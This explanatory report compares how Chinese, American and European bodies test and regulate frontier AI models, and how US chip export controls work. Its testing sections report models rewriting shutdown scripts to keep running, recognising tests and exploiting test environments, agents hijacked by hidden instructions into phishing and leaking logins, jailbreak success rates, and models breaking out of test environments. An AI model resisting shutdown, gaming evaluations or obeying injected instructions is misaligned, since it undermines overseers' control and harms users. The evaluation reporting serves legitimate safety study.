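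In the next update, from July 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The consultancy had just launched version 2.0 of the platform, so part of the increase may come from a change in how it measures risk. The threshold also depends on how Concordia AI set the scale. Crossing it is a good reason to test a model more closely, but does not show that the model could help cause a catastrophe.

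### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

On 26 November 2026 Concordia AI published a fuller study of a single model, the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), they agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The testers compared the model with its April predecessor and with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

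The DeepSeek model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open models in all five areas tested (the monitor's four plus harmful manipulation). It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology benchmarks. It was much safer than its predecessor, but still clearly worse than the other models at refusing to persuade people on harmful topics.

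The most striking result, from Concordia AI, is that V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases when it had no added guardrails (outside checks that an operator puts around a model). With guardrails, it did so in 12%. TC260's third framework had described this behaviour in September without naming a model.

Concordia AI advises caution with these numbers because the model often recognised that it was in a test, particularly in the shutdown exercises. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the shutdown script as an obstacle in a puzzle, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%. The model also showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although the testers found few actual shortcuts.

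### American and British government tests

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, is part of the standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from China's DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The best-known finding is about agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

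The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened. A twelvefold increase from 1% would be 12%, which would be a nuisance, but from 5% it would be 60%, which would make an agent unusable for anything important. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI has since tested newer models, beginning with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers a Zhipu model, is more favourable than its DeepSeek report. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the best of them for each task, but none succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models.

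GLM-5.2's protection against misuse was less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, and known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), it never refused. The model apparently refuses when a request is obviously malicious, and none of these tasks were. Defenders do similar work, so a developer cannot simply train the model to refuse all such tasks.

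GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but it answered far more than the American models and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer would have counted against the model.

A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and four days before it was due to publish the weights, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the two exercises was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

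The other exercise was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the strongest American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once someone has given it access and told it to.

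Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers had switched off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the test shows a weakness in Kimi K3 but not how much better the American safeguards are.

The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. PACEbench, a benchmark from researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions, includes real defences. Concordia AI reported in late 2025 that none of the seven models tested on it had got past them. Those models are now old, so the result is stronger evidence that defences matter than that they would stop Kimi K3.

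### CAICT's tests

CAICT's July 2025 assessment covered 15 coding models, of which nine were Alibaba's, four Zhipu's and two DeepSeek's. The academy rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

CAICT tested whether the models made mistakes and whether people could misuse them. In 32.7% of attempts, non-experts got working attack code by describing what they wanted, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When the testers asked for malicious changes to existing code, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. Against more advanced prompt attacks, they refused less than 40% of the time.

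The test included no American models, so these figures cannot show whether Chinese coding models are worse than others. But CAICT and CAISI both found that Chinese models help too readily with hacking, and their agreement is more convincing than either result alone because they have very different reasons for testing.

For its 2026 programme, CAICT invited companies to register their products for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI lists five categories of product, which are models, development platforms, applications, security tools and infrastructure. The tests include ones for coding models, AI smartphones and the share of programming that AI can do without help. A certificate is useful in advertising, and because registration is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay away.

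The academy also reported that the rate at which a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content rose by 200% under attack. It did not name the model, so buyers cannot tell which one the warning applies to.

### How much of the gap comes from open weights

CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models mix the effects of how a company trained its model with the effects of how people access it. In its 2025 test, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported. It did the same with GLM-5.2, so neither test included any filters that the Chinese companies use on their own services. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models ran with their companies' filters on, as they do for ordinary customers.

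This comparison fairly shows what a criminal can obtain, but it is a poor way to compare training because the American results include a layer of protection that the Chinese ones lack.

Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, which gives some idea of how much difference that layer makes. Besides cutting shutdown resistance from 40% to 12%, the guardrails raised the model's resistance to jailbreaks by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, with the largest gain in biology. Filters could therefore account for a good part of the gap CAISI measured.

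Training also affects how safe a model is. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, and GLM-5.2 appeared to be the hardest to hijack or jailbreak. All three are open-weight Chinese models, so the difference between them can't be due to openness or nationality. In Concordia AI's 2025 sample, open and closed models were about equally safe overall, and the open ones were notably worse only in biology.

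The best comparison would be between a Chinese model and an American open-weight model tested under the same conditions. CAISI's 2025 sample included one such American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the published jailbreak figure of 8% combines all the American reference models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did on its own.

Prompt tests also don't measure the risk that users will remove the safeguards from published weights, so CAISI treats its results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. A Chinese open model that refused as many requests as Claude would still be easier to misuse.

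### The testers' interests

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, and it is instructed to assess "adversary" AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements can still be accurate, and CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggests that its staff report politically inconvenient results. Politics is more likely to influence what they choose to test. Alongside hijacking and jailbreaks, CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in those of American models.

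China's CAICT says that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. An answer about Taiwan that follows the Chinese government's position could therefore raise a model's safety score in a Chinese test and lower it in an American one.

Concordia AI is a consultancy independent of both governments, but it works for some of the companies it tests. DeepSeek was a paying client, and Zhipu, whose model was used for comparison in the DeepSeek study, had helped write Concordia AI's guidance on open-weight models. Concordia AI still published the 40% figure, which reflected badly on DeepSeek.

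*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explicitly assesses seven Chinese developers as threats to American national security. Remler argues that the US government should ask what a Chinese model can do rather than how far it trails an American one. This makes sense for open models, since an attacker blocked from using a better closed model can still download a weaker open one. But Remler also counts censorship and China's industrial success as threats, which an engineer testing safeguards would not.

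*Red Lines* also reports that DeepSeek agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. The figure matches CAISI's from nine months earlier and is almost certainly the same result rather than independent confirmation. When the Chinese journal 文化纵横 published a translation, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), its editors wrote that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. They still included the report's figures, such as DeepSeek-R1's score of 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%.

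The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks, grades companies mainly on evidence other than model tests. Its seven reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek's F therefore partly reflects its failure to answer the survey.

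### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

Even testers with no stake in the outcome would produce numbers that are not directly comparable. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the American security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt to break a model's safeguards succeeds. For attempts involving biological weapons, that chance is 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If 30 attempts were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.971³⁰, or about 59%. A tester who counts single attempts could therefore describe the model as very safe, while one who keeps the best of 30 could describe it as quite unsafe.

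| Tester | What the score counts | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | Share of malicious requests answered | One common technique |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Share of requests fully answered | The most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model |
| Concordia AI, November 2026 | Points lost on a 100-point safety scale | Attacks that adapt to the model |
| CAICT, July 2025 | Share of requests refused | "Advanced" prompt attacks |
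| Gray Swan, 2026 | Chance of success per attempt | Single messages and longer conversations |

A model's score can shift even on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint test with Britain two weeks later. That 2.6-point difference is about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the joint test.

OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials in the experiment that CAICT cited, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro resisted shutdown in 40% of relevant cases. These rates can't be compared directly, because different testers ran the two experiments on models from different years, and V4 Pro often detected that it was being tested.

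## How American and European rules differ from China's

The CAC will not let a chatbot launch in China if it gives the wrong answers about Chinese politics. But neither China, the United States nor Europe requires developers to satisfy a regulator before release that a model can't help someone break into a computer network. The three systems differ in what they require developers to find out about this danger, whom developers must tell, and the penalties for failure.

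In the United States, the federal government relies on voluntary agreements, but two large states have passed binding laws on frontier developers. President Trump is trying to overturn state AI laws.

### What Washington asks of AI companies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures. Most are meant to speed up development, for example by cutting federal rules and approving data centres faster. The plan also encourages companies to publish open-weight models.

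A smaller part of the plan deals with danger. The administration told CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, which is why CAISI counted them when it tested DeepSeek. The administration recognised several of the dangers in TC260's framework, but the plan imposed no duties on developers.

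CAISI tests models only with their developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the law firm DWT (2026) calls a marked change from a largely hands-off approach. The order requires the Treasury and two security agencies to write classified tests of how well models can hack. If a model scores above a classified threshold, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had refused to sign a nearly identical order that allowed 90 days.

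The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that it creates no licence or clearance requirement. Its opening says that innovation should not be held back by "overly burdensome regulation".

The White House finished the testing framework on 3 August. It did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Chinese tests are more open in one respect, since anyone can look up how many questions TC260 requires and what counts as a pass. Secrecy makes some sense for tests of hacking, but DWT warns that it would also let officials widen or narrow their reviews without telling the public.

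Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed another voluntary accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord's text adds that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

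Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, but mentions no power to block a release.

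CAISI has become weaker. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its results, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money.

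In early November, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means voluntary steps by companies, the approach the administration has taken so far.

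### The attempt to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress has not passed a statute that preempts state AI safety laws, so the administration has tried other methods.

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 different ones.

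In July 2026 the FTC then asked for comments on a policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's would yield wherever it conflicted with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group favours state regulation, but its argument that a president cannot repeal a state law by order is fairly conventional legally.

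The administration may not need to win in court to weaken state AI laws. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. Legislators had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the change.

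The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June. A safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about advanced AI. The bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in California and New York.

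On 19 November Trahan called instead for a "floor", which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. That could decide whether the two state laws survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a floor more likely to pass there, but a bill would still need the Senate's approval and Trump's signature.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes the two laws as a state-led American approach in the absence of federal legislation.

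Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), such a developer must publish a framework setting out what it counts as a catastrophic risk, how it tests for such risks and what it will do about them. Before releasing a model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

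A "catastrophic risk" in these laws is a foreseeable chance that the model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no human oversight;
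- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Developers write their own thresholds and could make them lenient. But the state can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. Chinese companies face no such penalty for ignoring their December 2024 commitments.

The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that, after the governor's amendments, New York's law went no further in substance than California's. That is broadly right about what developers must publish, but less so about incident reporting, where New York sets a deadline of 72 hours and California allows 15 days. New York has also created an office to receive the reports and write further rules.

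### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a single binding law for all 27 member states. It covers the uses of AI and the general-purpose models behind them. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers have much stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the class if its abilities or number of users justify doing so.

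The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a misuser would. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

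That chapter names four risks: CBRN misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory chose almost the same four for its red lines. European and Chinese specialists therefore agree fairly closely about what could go wrong, but companies use the European list to comply with a law, while the Chinese list is a laboratory's advice.

Signatories must send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish summaries only if doing so would help reduce the risk. This may explain how Mistral had signed the code but had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded the company.

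The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, the Commission proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, in some cases until August 2028. It did not propose changing the 10^25 threshold or the four duties for systemic-risk models, or giving the developers of those models more time to comply.

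### One model in three places

A hypothetical company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model can find flaws in software, write working attacks and take over a small, poorly defended network by itself. The company earns $800 million a year and wants to publish the model's weights and run a public chatbot. It does enough business in each jurisdiction to fall under the local rules.

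A company in Beijing must file its chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and wait for approval. Only the CAC's provincial and central offices see the test results. The required test questions do not cover hacking, so the company can file without having tested for it.

The weights fall under the October 2026 export rules instead. The company must register with the commerce ministry. Because the model exceeds 10^26 operations, the company would also need a licence under the draft catalogue, though an automatic one. California requires developers of models above the same threshold to publish a safety report. Chinese officials could still object that the model is a malicious-code technology, which the draft bans from export.

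In California, the company must publish its framework and a report on the model before release. Publishing weights counts as release, so open-weight models are not exempt. The summary of the risk assessment is public, but the company may leave out details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its own models. The company does not need official approval to release the model. It may offer the model to the federal government for 30 days of testing, but can release it whatever the testers find.

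Under the EU's rules, the work starts much earlier. The company must notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass 10^25 operations, which it knows by the time training is about 3% complete. That is more than a year before some companies would consider writing a safety report. If the company follows the code, it tests the model's hacking ability, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office its reasoning by release. The Act relaxes some paperwork for open models, but not for those with systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to approve the release, though it can intervene at any point afterwards.

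Two months later, criminals download the weights, train the model to drop its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital's network for a week. Nobody dies, and the damage comes to $50 million.

If the hospital is in China, it must report the attack to the authorities within hours under incident rules that took effect in November 2025. Those rules apply to whoever runs the network. The developer has no clear duty, because the criminals ran their own copy of the model. If they had used the developer's chatbot, the developer would have had to cut them off and report them.

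The company would not have to report the attack in California or New York, because the damage is far below $1 billion and people directed the model. Even if the attack had killed 60 patients, it would not fit the definition of a catastrophic cyberattack, which requires the model to act without human oversight. Federal prosecutors could charge the criminals under existing computer crime law, and Trump told them in his June order to prioritize such cases.

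The European duty is wider, because the company must report any serious incident to the AI Office once it learns that its model was involved. The code sets a deadline of two days if an attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Lawyers could argue about whether a week's outage is irreversible, but the company would find it hard to justify not reporting $50 million in damage at all.

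Criminals who remove a model's safeguards probably do not become regulated developers anywhere. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the changes need more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

All three systems are weaker still when a model breaks out of a test environment before release, as TC260 says some have done, because a breakout that harms nobody might go unreported. The Chinese filing rules cover only public services. In California and New York, a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone, although a model's deception of its developer can also be reportable if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though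 signatories to the code agree to manage risks during development too.

The maximum fine for this company is $24 million in Europe, or 3% of its revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. China's highest fine for a network security failure is about $1.4 million, but the CAC can also suspend a service. For a company that depends on its chatbot, a suspension would cost far more than any of these fines.

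| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Binding tests cover political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, personal rights and unreliable answers. The voluntary framework adds weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | State laws cover CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and escape from control | The code covers CBRN misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
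| Binding force | Binding measures, voluntary framework | Binding in California, and in New York from January 2027; voluntary at federal level | Binding Act, voluntary code |
| Trigger | A public service that can influence opinion | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |
| Pre-release approval | Yes, for public chatbots | No | No, but the developer must notify the Commission |
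| Open weights | Outside the filing rules; automatic export licence under the draft | Same duties as closed models | Some exemptions, but none from the systemic-risk duties |
| Political content | Must follow the Party's limits | No limits for public models | No required political line |
| Penalties | Suspension; fines up to 10 million yuan | Up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million in New York | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market |

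### Two common simplifications

China regulates more than what AI may say. Of the 31 risks in its filing tests, 23 fall outside the "core socialist values" group, and its rules on AI companions deal with children's welfare and emotional dependence. Political content still gets the most attention in the tests, and it is the subject most likely to stop a company from launching.

China's 2021 rule on software vulnerabilities is even further from censorship. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may distribute tools made specifically for exploiting such flaws. The American equivalent, the vulnerability clearinghouse in Trump's June order, is voluntary. The drawback of the Chinese rule is that a state that hears of every flaw first can use it for spying as well as defence. The rule still shows that Chinese regulators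 will impose strict technical duties when they consider a danger urgent, though they have not yet done so for biological weapons or loss of control.

The largest American developers already have to publish safety frameworks and follow them or face a fine, which is more than Chinese law requires of Alibaba or DeepSeek on catastrophic risk. The New York law applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it could cover a Chinese company too, though New York might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office there.

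The United States has no federal law on frontier safety. Without one, Trump can promise Xi little more about American developers' safety practices than those companies have volunteered. Xi's government, by contrast, could turn a promise into binding measures within months.

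## How the American chip export rules work

Washington's export rules on the chips that frontier models need are binding, unlike its agreements on frontier safety. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its powers and lets it change the rules without prior notice or public comment. BIS has tightened the chip rules in most years since 2022, and under Trump it has also loosened them.

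### What needs a licence

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips come under code 3A090, and servers that contain them under 4A090. A product that fits a description on the list needs a licence for export to certain destinations. Other products may need one because of who the buyer is, such as a company on the Entity List, or how the buyer will use them.

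BIS consults other departments before it decides on an application, and the result depends heavily on the review policy for that destination. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS almost always refuses, while under "case-by-case" review it weighs each application. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply if they have a chance of approval.

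Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a chip can reach China without ever entering the United States. BIS claims authority over such chips in several ways:

- American products remain under the rules wherever they go, so a reseller in Malaysia may need a licence to send them on.
- A foreign product can fall under the rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value.
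- A foreign product can also fall under them if its maker used certain American technology or software, or factory equipment based on it. This is the foreign direct product rule.

The foreign direct product rule applies most widely, because almost every advanced chip factory depends on American tools. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List. Foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) then needed an American licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

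### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers processed. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

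Nvidia's specifications need some care here. Its advertised speeds often assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the headline figure. BIS counts speed without it. The H200, for example, has an advertised 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second, but only half of that, 1,979, counts towards its TPP:

- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
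- B200: about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

Multiplying by bit length stops a company from changing the result by quoting a chip's speed at a different bit length. The B200 can do about 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, twice its 8-bit speed, but the result is about 36,000 either way (9,000 × 4 or 4,500 × 8).

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Against the older limit of 4,800 TPP | Against the January 2026 limits |
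|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Over three times the limit | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Over four times the limit | Just below both |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | 7.5 times the limit | Above both |

The January 2026 limits are 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read from its memory. BIS apparently set both limits just above the specifications of the MI325X, which it names as an example of a qualifying chip.

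Memory bandwidth matters because a language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each piece. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 50 times a second, an H200 60 times and a B200 100 times. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, but for a single user it would write only about 20% faster. Developers partly get around this by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Still, a limit on TPP alone would not account for much of a chip's value for running models.

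BIS counts bandwidth to memory inside and outside the chip's package, and over any link to memory that the maker has not already counted as a connection to other chips. A designer therefore can't get under the limit by moving the memory elsewhere.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022, BIS released the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and some of the controls took effect the same day, according to JD Supra. BIS has described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

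Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip reached 4,800 on what is now the TPP scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections. The H800 did AI calculations as fast as the H100, so Chinese buyers lost almost no performance on each chip, but some efficiency when they linked thousands of them.

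BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection-speed test, so that 4,800 TPP alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that test, a company could have sold several small, efficient chips in place of one large one.

A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside both categories. Nvidia evidently designed it around these thresholds.

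Since November 2023, BIS has also required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are for an office in another country. Chinese companies could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary, though they could still rent the chips.

In December 2024 BIS restricted parts that Chinese chipmakers need. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip, and extended its authority over more foreign-made items. Huawei can design a good processor, but without this memory the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The stated purpose was to slow China's production of advanced chips for weapons and military AI.

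### The diffusion rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Companies in close allies such as Britain and Japan could have used broad exceptions, while most other countries would have had limits on how many chips they could import. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained shut out.

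The rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations.

Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second class. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The repeal removed the control on model weights, a month after China's commerce ministry proposed requiring licences to export models trained with the same amount of compute.

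The long gap caused confusion about which older rules still applied, particularly the licence requirement covering Chinese companies abroad. BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 telling exporters that they still needed a licence in those cases. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended it.

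### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The regulations allow BIS to do this without publishing a new rule. The requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, so the government had started to control the features that made the H20 useful despite its low TPP. According to Nvidia, officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

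In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that it was better to have Chinese developers depend on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

The two decisions reflected different concerns about the same chip. In April officials emphasised what China might do with the H20, and in July they emphasised what Chinese developers would use if they couldn't get it.

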